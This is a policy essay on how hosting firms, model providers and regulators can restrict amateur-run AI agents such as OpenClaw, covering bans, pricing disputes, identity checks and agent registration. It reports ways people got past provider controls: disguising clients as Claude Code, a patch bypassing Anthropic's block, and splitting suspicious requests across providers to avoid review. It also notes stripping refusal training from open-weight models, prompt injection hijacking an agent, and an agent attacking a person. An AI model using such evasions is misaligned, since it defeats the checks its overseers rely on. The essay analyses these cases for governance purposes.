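Companies can also enforce their terms badly. In 2019, DigitalOcean's automated check for cryptocurrency mining mistakenly locked the account of a small company called Raisup and switched off its servers. DigitalOcean's *An Update on Last Week's Customer Shutdown Incident* acknowledges that mistakes in handling the false alarm led to a second lock and a message permanently denying the customer access. DigitalOcean restored the account after the owner complained on Twitter, and a customer with no audience might not have got it back.

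The system monitored heavy computing and unusual patterns in how customers created servers. An agent that started several servers at three in the morning might fit those patterns, and its operator would be asleep when the company sent questions.

Most companies allow appeals but judge them themselves. ClawHub lets a publisher download the scan results, fix the skill and submit it again, and OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* provides a form for people who have lost their accounts. GitHub accepts appeals for six months after a decision. It is harder to find out how often appeals succeed. Anthropic, a model provider, reported about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and 1,700 reversals, or 3%. Outsiders can't tell whether such a low rate means that the bans were mostly right or that the company rarely admits mistakes.

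Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosting services must normally give users reasons when they remove content or suspend an account for breaking their terms. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must also accept complaints about these decisions free of charge for at least six months, and may not leave the outcome entirely to software. Users can then take the dispute to an independent body. American customers mostly have only the rights their contract gives them.

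It would be reasonable to demand more of the companies that are hardest to replace. An operator who loses a server can rent another the same afternoon, but a programmer banned from GitHub may lose access to years of work and to most of the people they work with. The prospect of that loss makes a ban a strong deterrent, so an independent appeal matters most on the sites with the most effective penalties. For a cheap server, it is probably enough for the host to suspend service before ending it, explain why, and give the customer time to retrieve their files.

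### Moving to a laxer company

If one company enforces its rules, an operator can go to another that doesn't. Some hosts advertise that they ignore complaints. In November 2008, internet companies cut off McColo, a Californian host whose customers controlled large networks of spam-sending computers. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost immediately, but returned to its previous level within about four months.

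The spammers moved because spam was their business, but most amateurs have no such reason to look for a lax host. Suppose that a host isolates 1,000 servers with exposed control pages, and that 700 operators close the page, 200 move the agent to a computer at home and 100 take the same configuration to a laxer host. The number of exposed pages falls by about 90%, and most of the displacement is harmless, because an agent behind a home router is usually hidden from the internet.

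Pushing agents off hosting services and onto home computers does more damage when the problem is the agent's behaviour. An agent can harass people just as well from a home computer, and there is no longer a hosting company that could identify the operator or cut off the agent.

Operators can switch marketplaces even more easily, often without noticing. ClawHub had about 67,000 skills in May, while skills.sh listed more than 1.3 million by October 18, according to Gao and colleagues. An agent can also install a skill directly from GitHub. Stricter screening on ClawHub would therefore protect only operators who get their skills there. A check inside OpenClaw would cover skills from every source, unless the operator had turned it off.

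Displacement is less of a problem for websites than for hosting companies or skill marketplaces, because websites are harder to replace. A banned operator's main option is to open another account, which a site can make less useful by holding each new account's first few edits for review. The delay would frustrate an agent's operator and a human newcomer about equally, but a newcomer who plans to stay for years has more reason to put up with it.

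## Restrictions by model providers

An agent banned from one website can still operate elsewhere, but an agent that loses its language model can do nothing until its operator connects another. Most operators rent their model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. If the parent's school alert runs every half hour and calls the model three times per check, it makes 144 calls to the provider a day. The provider can read or refuse any of those calls, and it usually has the operator's payment card on file.

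Providers restrict agents in four ways. They can raise the price, which affects people in proportion to how much they use the model, whatever they use it for. They can ban certain client software (the program that sends the requests), so customers may use the provider's own app but not OpenClaw. They can forbid certain uses and monitor prompts and replies for violations. They can also require customers to prove who they are. Monitoring and identity checks mainly serve safety, but the best-known restrictions on OpenClaw in 2026 concerned price and client software.

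### Anthropic's changes of policy

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models in two main ways. Customers with an API key, a secret code that identifies their account, pay by the token, a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Subscribers pay a fixed price, between $20 and $200 a month in early 2026, and can use the models up to a limit. The limits are high enough to make a subscription far cheaper for heavy users.

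Anthropic intended its subscriptions for use with its own apps, including its coding tool, Claude Code. Other developers got around this by making their software look like Claude Code. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*, the open-source coding agent OpenCode copied the labels that Claude Code attaches to each request.

On January 9, 2026, users found within a few hours that they could no longer connect OpenCode and Clawdbot (later renamed OpenClaw) through their subscriptions. Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar explained that tools imitating Claude Code created unusual traffic without the diagnostic data Claude Code sends, which made faults hard to trace. Anthropic's filters had also banned some customers by mistake. PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non-official Claude API connections* (2026) reports that the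 company had lifted all known mistaken bans by the next day. By then, a developer had posted a patch to bypass the block.

In February, Anthropic changed its documentation to say that using a subscription login in "any other product, tool, or service" would break its terms. After an outcry, the company said nothing was changing (Engineer's Codex, *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*). An amateur who read both statements could not have known whether their agent was allowed.

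Late on Friday, April 3, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that subscriptions would no longer cover outside agent frameworks, starting with OpenClaw. The change took effect the next day. Operators could still use Claude with OpenClaw if they paid by the token. Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026) offered subscribers a one-time credit if they claimed it by April 17. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, and the investor Dave Morin tried to negotiate softer terms and, by their own account, won only a week's delay.

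Anthropic soon loosened the ban. By April 21, according to OpenClaw's documentation as quoted by KOCPC, Anthropic staff had told the project that its agents could again use a subscription by going through Claude Code's own program. In mid-May, Anthropic announced that from June 15 each subscriber would get a separate monthly credit for outside agents, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan and spent at the per-token price. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) quotes the developer Theo Browne's estimate that users of several outside tools would get 25 times less for their money.

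Anthropic paused the credit on June 15, the day it was due to start, so it never took effect. Many accounts of the episode leave this out. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), outside apps still draw on the ordinary subscription limits. Since October 7, the Max, Ultra and Team plans have also included some monthly credit for usage billed by the token.

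The rules on running agents through a subscription are still confusing. OpenClaw's *Anthropic* describes how an operator can run an agent through Claude Code while signed in to their own subscription. However, Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids outside developers from routing requests through subscription logins on behalf of their users, and says the company may enforce this without notice. The two are consistent if the rule is aimed at businesses that resell access, not at people running OpenClaw on their own computers, but few amateurs could be expected to work that out.

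### Google's bans and OpenAI's welcome

Google acted more abruptly in February. Some operators had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, Google's coding platform, to get more use of its Gemini models than they otherwise would have. Google cut them off without warning, including customers who paid $250 a month. Varun Mohan, a Google DeepMind engineer, called the usage "malicious" because it had slowed the service for others, but accepted that some users had not known they were breaking the terms.

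Several people said they had lost their whole Google account, which would have included their email, but Google DeepMind told VentureBeat that it had cut off only Antigravity (*Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users*). The company began restoring access on February 27, according to DeepakNess (2026), a blogger who thought it should have warned people first.

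A post on Google's developer forum shows how such a ban can affect a beginner. In *Appeal for Account / API Access Suspension (Unintentional ToS Violation)*, Tim_PEI explained that they were learning about agents and had not understood the rules. They had already deleted the stored logins and removed the related software, and they promised to use an official key in future. The ban changed this operator's behaviour more than any official warning is known to have done, but a warning from Google might have been enough.

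OpenAI welcomed the customers its rivals were turning away. In January, within about a day of Anthropic's block, OpenCode worked with OpenAI to release a version that accepted ChatGPT subscriptions. On May 2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that people could sign in to OpenClaw with a ChatGPT account. The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend for the most popular open-source* (2026) put the price of a basic package at $23 a month, with $20 for the subscription and $3 for a service that manages the agent. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that when Anthropic announced its separate credit later that month, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, its coding agent.

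When an operator uses an OpenAI model, OpenClaw now by default lets OpenAI's Codex program run the loop in which the model chooses an action and reads the result. OpenAI could build limits into Codex that would be hard to apply from its servers alone, though an operator could switch to another model.

### Cost, capacity and competition

Cherny explained Anthropic's restrictions by saying that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that the company had to manage its capacity. An agent can send thousands of requests a day, while the fixed price is based on use by a person, who stops to read the answers and to sleep. Neither Anthropic nor Google presented its restrictions as a response to harm.

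The Next Web's estimate that one agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of tokens a day must describe extreme cases. Anthropic then charged $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so $1,000 would buy about 230,000 input tokens every minute for 24 hours. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* put the cost of demanding personal use at $25 to $50 a day. That is still at least $750 a month, while Anthropic's most expensive individual plan cost $200 a month at the time.

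One subscriber asked why Anthropic cared which program people used if the usage limits were the same. Part of the answer is caching, which lets a provider store the processed beginning of a prompt and reuse it if that part hasn't changed. Without caching, the model has to process the whole prompt again at every step. Anthropic designed Claude Code to take advantage of caching, but according to Cherny, outside tools often did not. Two customers who send the same amount of text can therefore cost the company different amounts.

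Steinberger saw a commercial motive, accusing Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product and then locking out open source. The timing partly supports him. Google's bans came about a week after he announced that he was joining OpenAI, and Anthropic's cut-off came seven weeks after the announcement. But Anthropic had first blocked outside software in January, before he joined, and the cost problem was real. Both motives probably played a part. Anthropic could have charged for the computing each customer used, whichever program sent the request, which would have dealt with the cost without favouring Claude Code.

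The complaint about user choice is weaker as long as operators can still buy tokens for use with any software, because what they lost was a discount, though a large one. Their complaint about notice is stronger, since some had organised their work or family life around an agent and had less than a day to find an alternative. A month's warning would have been reasonable for a change in price, although a provider may have to act at once when an agent is attacking someone.

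The April announcement is the best example so far of how quickly a company can act on these operators. Anthropic changed the terms overnight for every subscriber who used OpenClaw, in every country it serves, without finding out who they were. OpenClaw's maintainers can't do anything comparable, because each operator has to install each update. If attackers were exploiting a serious flaw in old versions of OpenClaw, a provider could refuse requests from those versions until their operators updated them.

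That would work only if the software identified itself accurately, and banning it gives developers a reason to disguise it. OpenClaw's documentation still describes one type of subscription login in which its requests carry a Claude Code version number. A provider that wants to be able to stop dangerous versions in an emergency may do better to allow OpenClaw on condition that it gives its real name and version.

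Higher prices do little to prevent harm in the meantime. If the agent MJ Rathbun made 30 calls of 50,000 tokens each to research and write its attack on Scott Shambaugh, those calls would cost about $3 at Claude Sonnet 5.5's current price of $2 per million input tokens. A higher price might even make some agents more dangerous by pushing operators towards cheaper models, which OpenClaw's security documentation describes as generally easier to hijack.

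### Bans for dangerous use

Providers also act on safety grounds. They run programs called classifiers that automatically score prompts and replies for signs of forbidden activity, and investigators examine the most serious cases. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for misuse related to cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026, about 16 a week. These were only some of the accounts it banned in that period. It chose them because it had enough detail to study the attackers' methods.

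The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report include financially motivated individuals and a politically motivated hacker who each kept up attacks on several victims. The company judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic banned the accounts in every case and, where appropriate, shared what it had learned with the authorities and other companies.

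The report sorts the misuse into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud, and copying the abilities of Claude models. All of them involve people who wanted a harmful result or at least knew what they were doing, so none covers an operator who gives an agent a vague goal and stops watching.

That is partly a sensible priority, since a cyberattack can do far more damage than a rude blog post. It also reflects what a classifier can recognise. A request for working malware looks suspicious by itself. But when Andrew's agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, the provider would have seen a request to cancel a booking. It would not have seen whose booking it was unless the agent had mentioned this in an earlier step.

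Providers can also ban the wrong person. The politically motivated hacker in Anthropic's report used stolen API keys, so the payment records led to the victims of the theft. OpenClaw keeps such keys mostly in files in the operator's home folder, so a badly secured agent makes them easy to steal. An amateur could lose an account and receive a large bill because of someone else's attack. Providers can reduce this risk by letting customers set a low spending limit and, when a key's usage suddenly changes, by suspending the key before banning its owner.

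### Identity checks

In 2026, providers began asking some customers to prove who they were. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask when a customer uses certain capabilities or during routine checks. An individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Another company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them, for instance during an appeal, and discloses them when the law requires it. A victim with a court order would therefore be much more likely to get a real name from a verified account than from one with only an email address and a prepaid card.

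OpenAI applies its strictest checks to its most dangerous capabilities. Its Daybreak programme gives approved customers models that refuse fewer requests about hacking, which security researchers need to make for legitimate tests. According to OpenAI, individuals must be adults, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that makes it hard for a thief to take over a verified account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that members who don't meet the security requirements return to the standard models.

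This limits the loss of privacy to people who want something unusually powerful, and ordinary users who object can decline. It also leaves out most amateur operators, whose agents can do plenty of damage with a standard model. MJ Rathbun needed only the ability to search the web and write persuasive prose.

A provider could extend the checks to every customer who runs an agent. As with hosting companies, the checks would mainly help trace operators after a harm. They would also exclude people without the right documents and connect real names to very private conversations. Those seem like serious drawbacks for the parent with the school alert, whose tool reads only one sender's emails.

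### Splitting work between providers

People who mean to do harm also switch between providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, so each company has only part of the record. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence campaign, probably Russian, that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that such groups may use different models at different stages of an operation.

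Suppose providers review any account that makes ten suspicious requests in a day. An agent that makes 24 such requests in a day through one company will trigger a review. If its operator splits them evenly between three companies, each sees only eight and none reviews the account. Providers could lower the threshold, but they would then have to review many more innocent customers.

Model providers could also share their warnings with each other, as Anthropic already does in some serious cases. Banks share information about suspected fraud in a similar way. But a mistaken warning could cut someone off from every major model at once, so a shared system would need an independent appeals process.

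Many amateurs unintentionally reduce this problem by switching models through a routing service such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to different providers and sends a single bill. The service handles all their requests, so it could become a gatekeeper itself, although it currently does little with them.

A banned user can also open more accounts with the same company. CyberScoop reports that people linked to Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train Alibaba's own models on them, with nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak. That averages about 860 exchanges a day per account, which a busy agent might produce. An amateur is unlikely to organise anything of this size but could open a second account in a few minutes.

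Competition also limits how strict a provider can be. *Anthropic hits pause on Claude Agent SDK billing change for now* suggests that Anthropic may have dropped its June plan partly because OpenAI was reportedly considering price cuts, and because a proposed class action that week accused Anthropic of exaggerating what its most expensive plans included. A restriction that raises costs for every operator gives them all a reason to leave. Competition should be less of an obstacle to restrictions based on harm, because banning the few operators whose agents harass people would lose a provider very little revenue, although finding them would be expensive.

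### Open-weight models and the cost of running one at home

Running an open-weight model at home avoids providers altogether, but in late 2026 the best such models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the strongest models on sale. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average gap had been about three months. These comparisons rely mostly on benchmarks, which may overstate how well open-weight models perform when an agent has to keep track of a task for hours.

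The best open-weight models are also too large for almost any home. The memory that a model needs, in gigabytes, is roughly

billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

where the parameters are the numbers that make up the model. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, needs about 15 gigabytes, plus some room for the conversation. It fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes, like the one Forrester's analyst owned. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters and needs around 500 gigabytes. Apple had stopped selling its 512-gigabyte desktop computer by April, and the analyst found a five-month wait for the version with half as much memory.

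For a home agent, the relevant gap is therefore between the strongest models and those that fit on a single graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated this gap at six to twelve months. Models that far behind are good enough to sort email or write a blog post. The cheap Mac Minis that hobbyists bought in January probably ran only the agent framework in most cases, while the model ran on a provider's servers.

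Saving money is rarely a good reason to run the model at home. Suppose each of the school alert's 144 daily calls sends 20,000 tokens and gets 300 back, and a suitable home computer costs $2,500 and uses about $12 of electricity a month (an average of 100 watts at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour). The token prices below are those OpenClaw's documentation listed for Claude models in November 2026.

| Way of paying for the model | Cost per month | Time until the home computer is cheaper |
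|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, by the token | $9 | Never |
| $20 subscription, if its limits are high enough | $20 | About 27 years |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, by the token, with caching | $96 | 30 months |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, by the token, without caching | $186 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5, by the token, without caching | $372 | 7 months |
| Heavy use at $25 a day | $750 | Between 3 and 4 months |

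The caching figure assumes that the second and third calls in each check reuse the text of the first. The home computer's electricity alone costs more than Haiku's tokens. The later rows make the home computer look better than it is, because a model that fits on one graphics card is a closer substitute for Haiku than for Opus. Someone who already owns a gaming computer doesn't have to spend the $2,500, but still saves little or nothing compared with using the cheapest paid model.

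Privacy is a better reason to run a model at home, because the school's notes about the children never go to a model provider. But this also removes the provider's monitoring, identity checks and ability to cut the agent off. Developers train most open-weight models to refuse some harmful requests, but people with modest skill can remove much of that training and share the modified model for others to download.

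### Where operators went after April

No published figures seem to show how the mix of models used with OpenClaw changed after April 4. OpenRouter ranks models and apps by the tokens that pass through its service, but those rankings leave out people who connect directly to a provider or sign in with a subscription, and it was the subscribers whom the change affected. OpenClaw's installation count does not show the mix of models either. OpenAI and Anthropic could answer much of the question, without identifying anyone, by each publishing how many accounts connect through OpenClaw every month.

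The rest of the evidence is anecdotal. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reports that some users were looking into running models on their own computers. In May, many people replying to an Anthropic manager's post said they were moving to Codex, though customers who publicly threaten to leave often stay.

Forrester's analyst gives the fullest account of how one person responded to the email from Anthropic. The analyst priced several computers, found the best ones out of stock, and instead used OpenRouter to send the assistant's requests to Kimi, which cut costs to about a twentieth. Anyone may download Kimi, but the analyst was still renting it from a company that could refuse the requests or keep a record of them. The analyst kept the Claude subscription for serious coding, but Anthropic could no longer see what the assistant was doing.

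## Registration of operators and agents

An operator who switches model providers starts again with a clean record. Registration would create one record that persists across models, hosting companies and marketplaces. People use "registration" for four different measures, which prove different things to different people.

| Measure | Familiar example | What it proves | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
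| Licensing a person | Driving licence | The holder passed a test or met another condition | Police, and any company that asks to see it |
| Listing an operator | Register of drone owners | Somebody gave the authorities a name and address | The authority that keeps the list |
| Giving an agent an identifier | Number plate | Two actions came from the same agent, and perhaps that a known person answers for it | Websites and other agents that deal with it |
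| Keeping a voluntary list of trusted agents | Privacy seal on a website | The agent's maker promised to follow certain rules, or an assessor checked | Customers and websites choosing which agents to accept |

Only a licence deals with operators' lack of skill. American drone hobbyists have to pass a free online safety test, which lets them correct wrong answers until they pass. OpenClaw's installer could include a similar test on prompt injection and approvals, so that beginners would at least know the risks existed. Such a test wouldn't have helped Jack Luo, the computer science student whose agent made him a dating profile, because he would have passed easily.

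A list of operators is of little use without identifiers for their agents. Even if a register had listed a million operators, Scott Shambaugh couldn't have used it to find out which of them ran MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked him. A register of car owners helps victims because cars carry number plates that link them to their owners.

Voluntary lists can attract untrustworthy members. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, often without checking their policies. In a 2009 study, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dishonest sites have more to gain from a seal, and a voluntary list of agents could have the same problem unless somebody tests the agents before they join.

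### How an agent identifier could work

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) proposes an ID that combines a unique identifier with other information, such as past incidents or safety certificates. Each instance of a system (roughly a single conversation) would get its own ID, because two copies of the same model can behave differently. For an agent that runs for months, one identifier per installation would be simpler.

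Suppose that Andrew, whose agent booked his gym classes, had wanted an identifier for it. The process might go like this:

1. During installation, the software creates two matching keys. The private key stays on Andrew's computer and produces signatures. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but can't forge one.
2. Andrew proves who he is to an issuer, perhaps a bank or a post office. The issuer signs a certificate saying that a known person answers for whoever holds this key. The certificate shows a random number instead of his name.
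3. The agent signs each request it sends to the gym. The signature covers the web address and the time, so a thief who copies the request can't use it on another site or a week later.
4. The gym's server checks the signature, confirms that it trusts the issuer, and makes sure the certificate is still valid. It then applies its own rules for agents, such as a limit of ten requests an hour.
5. If someone steals the private key or the agent misbehaves, the issuer revokes the certificate. A published list of revoked numbers works only if websites read it, so the issuer might instead let certificates expire after a day and refuse to renew this one.

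Chan and colleagues identify three attacks an ID system has to withstand, and suggest that existing technology can deal with them. An attacker who invented an ID would lack the issuer's signature, and one who copied Andrew's ID would lack his private key. An encrypted connection would prevent anyone from altering the ID on its way to the gym.

Much of that technology is already in use. In 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued a standard for signing web requests. A newer proposal called Web Bot Auth applies it to bots. The bot's owner publishes a public key at a web address, and each request includes that address. OpenAI was early to use it, for its ChatGPT agent. An amateur could do the same with a domain name costing about $10 a year, though few would know how.

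Web Bot Auth proves only that a request came from whoever controls the key at that address. Binding the key to an accountable person is harder when the agent is self-hosted, because no company stands between the operator and the website. Chan and colleagues leave this problem to later work, suggesting Let's Encrypt as a possible model. Let's Encrypt automatically issues free security certificates to websites, so even tiny sites have them. But it checks that applicants control their sites and doesn't check who they are, so it shows how to issue millions of keys cheaply but not how to tie them to people.

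A valid signature also doesn't show who decided on an action. If a prompt injection makes Andrew's agent cancel someone's class, the agent will sign the cancellation as usual. A thief who had Andrew's private key could sign anything until the issuer revoked the certificate. Chan and colleagues warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, because an innocent person may not have the expertise to show that the system failed.

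The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with agents inside businesses. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks how a company should identify agents on its systems and issue, update and revoke their keys. According to a conference session description, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to say whether such schemes would work at scale, and nothing since seems to have settled the question for amateurs.

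### Keeping the operator's name sealed

An identifier can make an operator traceable without displaying the operator's name. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the operator's identity and reveal it when someone needs it for legal action, much as an internet provider can identify a customer during a criminal investigation.

In Shambaugh's case, GitHub could have shown the agent's number next to its comments. Shambaugh would have taken the number and the blog post to a court. If the court was satisfied that he had a real claim, it would have ordered the issuer to name the operator. Going through a single issuer instead of the four-step trace in the earlier illustration would raise the chance of success from 24% to 70%, provided the agent carried an identifier.

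Under this arrangement, the issuer knows the operator's name but not what the agent does, while websites see what the agent does but not the name. However, if an agent showed every website the same number, the sites could compare records and build a profile of its operator, much as advertisers do with cookies. The issuer could prevent this by giving the agent a different number for each website. Each site could still ban the number it saw, and the issuer could link the agent's numbers after a serious harm.

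The United States already has a similar system for drones. Most drones that need registration must broadcast their position and either a serial number or a temporary session number. Anyone nearby can read the broadcast with a phone app, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can match the number to a name, which it may share with the police. This protects privacy less than requiring a court order would, because the same government keeps the register and decides when to open it.

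### The proposals of 2026

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who or what would register | Would it reach a private person with free software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (US) | Introduced in the Senate on July 21, in committee | Providers of agents that use large platforms' special interfaces | Only if the person wants to use one of those interfaces |
| Agent identity platform (China) | Under exploration | Agents, with details undecided | Not so far |
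| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Introduced in the House in September | Organisations would list the agents on their own networks | No, except when someone brings an agent to work |
| NIST's agent identity project (US) | Demonstration planned | Nothing, since it concerns technical methods | No, though free software could adopt the methods |

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29 and introduced the bill three weeks later. It mainly aims to give shoppers a choice of agents. Platforms with more than 50 million American customers would have to open an interface to agents that their users had authorised. The draft text, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would require an agent's provider to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent uses such an interface. The FTC could let providers register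 by self-declaration, and platforms could refuse agents from unregistered providers.

The draft counts as a provider anyone who runs an agent, even if only for themselves. The parent with the school alert might therefore have to register with a federal agency to connect the agent to a large email service through the service's new interface. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reads the introduced bill as assuming that consumers will get their agents from other companies, so self-hosting was probably not the main concern.

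If amateurs did register in large numbers, the FTC would struggle to process them. The draft gives the FTC or an approved certification body 180 days to evaluate each registration. At ten minutes each, a million registrations would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 160 people working full time for half a year, and the FTC has little more than a thousand employees. It would have to rely on outside certifiers or on software that accepted nearly every declaration, and the registry would then show little more than who had submitted a form.

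The bill protects an agent's user much more than anyone else. An agent must follow its user's directions, keep the user's data safe and record its actions in real time, though the draft lets the user have records deleted. Someone who runs their own agent would owe these duties mostly to themselves. A platform may shut out an agent that repeatedly helps with fraud or malicious activity, but this would have done little for Shambaugh, who was attacked once. The gym where Andrew's agent took a stranger's place is far too small for the bill to cover, and GitHub might also fall short of the required 50 million American customers.

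Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers University, raises two further problems in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*. First, nobody can yet produce the reliable records of an agent's reasoning that an audit would require. Second, Goodman doubts that a registry should depend on the FTC now that the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners. An administration could target its critics by deregistering providers. This risk seems small for a shopping agent, but it would grow if social media sites began to require registration before an agent could post.

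China's proposal is at an earlier stage than some news reports suggest. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes plans for a national platform that would give agents digital IDs so the authorities could trace them. The summary of Caixin's analysis, *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, lists the platform as "under exploration", which is closer to the May policy's wording. That policy creates no duties for private users, but a large Chinese app could later refuse agents without an ID. Home operators would then have to register their agents to use them with the app, even if no law required it.

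The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST to write standards that help organisations find the agents on their own networks, verify who built and operates them, and cut off their access (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). NIST would have a year to write them after the bill became law. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them (Sabin, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The bill is much narrower than its sponsor, the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer, made it sound when he compared agents with cars and said it puts "a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country" (quoted in IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026).

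Under such standards, an office might discover and block an employee's personal OpenClaw agent on the company network. The block would no longer affect the agent once the employee took the laptop home.

### Registering hobby drones

None of these proposals would make every amateur register. The United States has tried that with other technologies, including drones.

In December 2015, the FAA began requiring hobbyists to register if they flew a drone weighing more than 250 grams. Registration took a few minutes online, cost $5 for three years and covered all of a hobbyist's drones. Hobbyists had to write their registration number on each drone. Those who failed to register could face a civil fine of up to $27,500, and in criminal cases a fine of up to $250,000 and up to three years in prison.

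A drone hobbyist named John Taylor challenged the registration rule, and in *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017) a federal appeals court held that it violated a 2012 law forbidding the FAA to make new rules for model aircraft. The agency offered refunds to hobbyists who wanted to leave the register. In December 2017, seven months after the ruling, Congress restored the requirement in a defence bill. The FAA had lost because it lacked the legal power to require registration, so a legislature that wanted to register agent operators could avoid the same problem by clearly authorising it.

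By the rule's first anniversary, the FAA had about 616,000 registrations. Compliance is hard to calculate because most registrations were for owners, while sales figures are for drones. A trade forecast from early 2016 implied that Americans would buy about 1.4 million drones above the weight limit in 2015 and 2016. On that forecast, 44% of owners registered if each bought one drone, or 66% if they bought an average of 1.5. These estimates ignore older drones and ones that crashed, and the forecast may have been wrong, but compliance was probably around half.

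By late 2024, the number of current recreational registrations had fallen to about 390,000. Many hobbyists had presumably lost interest, and others just never renewed. A register of agents would go out of date faster, because people can install an agent in an afternoon and abandon it the same week.

### The end of the CB radio licence

Citizens band (CB) radio lets people talk over short distances without passing an exam. In the early 1970s, American users needed a $20 licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and had to identify themselves on air by a call sign. After the 1973 oil crisis, truck drivers used CB to warn each other about police enforcing the new speed limit, and the hobby became a craze. Many people never got a licence and used invented names called "handles".

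To make compliance easier, the FCC cut the CB licence fee to $4 in 1975 and abolished it in 1977. At the peak, it received about a million applications a month. The licence did not show whether its holder was skilled, and to trace an unlicensed user, the FCC had to send staff with direction-finding equipment after someone who might be transmitting from a moving truck. In 1983, the FCC ended individual licences and let anyone use CB without applying, as long as they followed the rules.

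The FCC continued to regulate equipment. Manufacturers still had to build radios that met technical standards, including a power limit, and the agency had already banned the sale of amplifiers that many CB users bought to exceed that limit. This resembles a safe default, since a buyer who knew nothing about the rules got a radio that mostly followed them. The equipment rules worked through a small number of companies selling physical products. OpenClaw's maintainers could choose better defaults, but a government can't stop a free program at the border or remove it from shops.

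### What made registration workable

Registration has worked best for cars. Cars are large and have a number on the outside, people usually buy them from dealers who handle the paperwork, and they drive them past police officers and cameras. Drones have some of these advantages. They come in a box with a serial number, and people can see them fly, although nobody can read the number of a drone overhead without the radio broadcast. CB radios also came from shops, but once a user was on the air, nobody could see the radio or tell whether its owner had a licence.

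An agent has no serial number, point of sale or visible use, but in one respect it is easier to check than a car. A website can check the signature on every request in a fraction of a second, while a police officer can look at only a few number plates. The website can also check an identifier before the agent does anything, whereas CB radio licensing failed partly because nobody checked a licence before the user started talking.

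Web security certificates spread this way. Chan and colleagues point out that they became normal without a central enforcer, after browsers began warning visitors about sites that lacked them. No government had to find millions of website owners, because the owners got certificates on their own to keep visitors from seeing a warning.

### Careful operators register and dangerous ones don't

The usual objection to compulsory registration is that it mostly registers careful operators and misses most of the dangerous ones. Suppose that 10,000 of a million operators are dangerous, and that only 5% of them register, compared with 60% of the others. The register would then contain 594,000 careful operators and 500 dangerous ones. The authorities would spend nearly all their effort on people they had no reason to worry about, while 9,500 dangerous operators remained unregistered.

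Supporters can reply that websites could refuse unregistered agents. In the example, about 98% of the 405,500 unregistered operators are careful, so a website that refused all their agents would turn away roughly 42 careful operators for each dangerous one. However, the threat of refusal should persuade more careful people to register. If 95% of all careful operators did, websites would turn away only about five of them for each dangerous one.

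The objection also applies only to people who cause harm deliberately, such as scammers, who will avoid registering. Most amateurs who cause harm are probably just inattentive, and inattentive people accept defaults. If OpenClaw created an identifier during setup and signed requests with it by default, careless operators would use one without thinking about it. The software couldn't verify who the operator is, so the identifier would prove only that two actions came from the same agent, but that is enough for a website to block the agent or limit how fast it can act.

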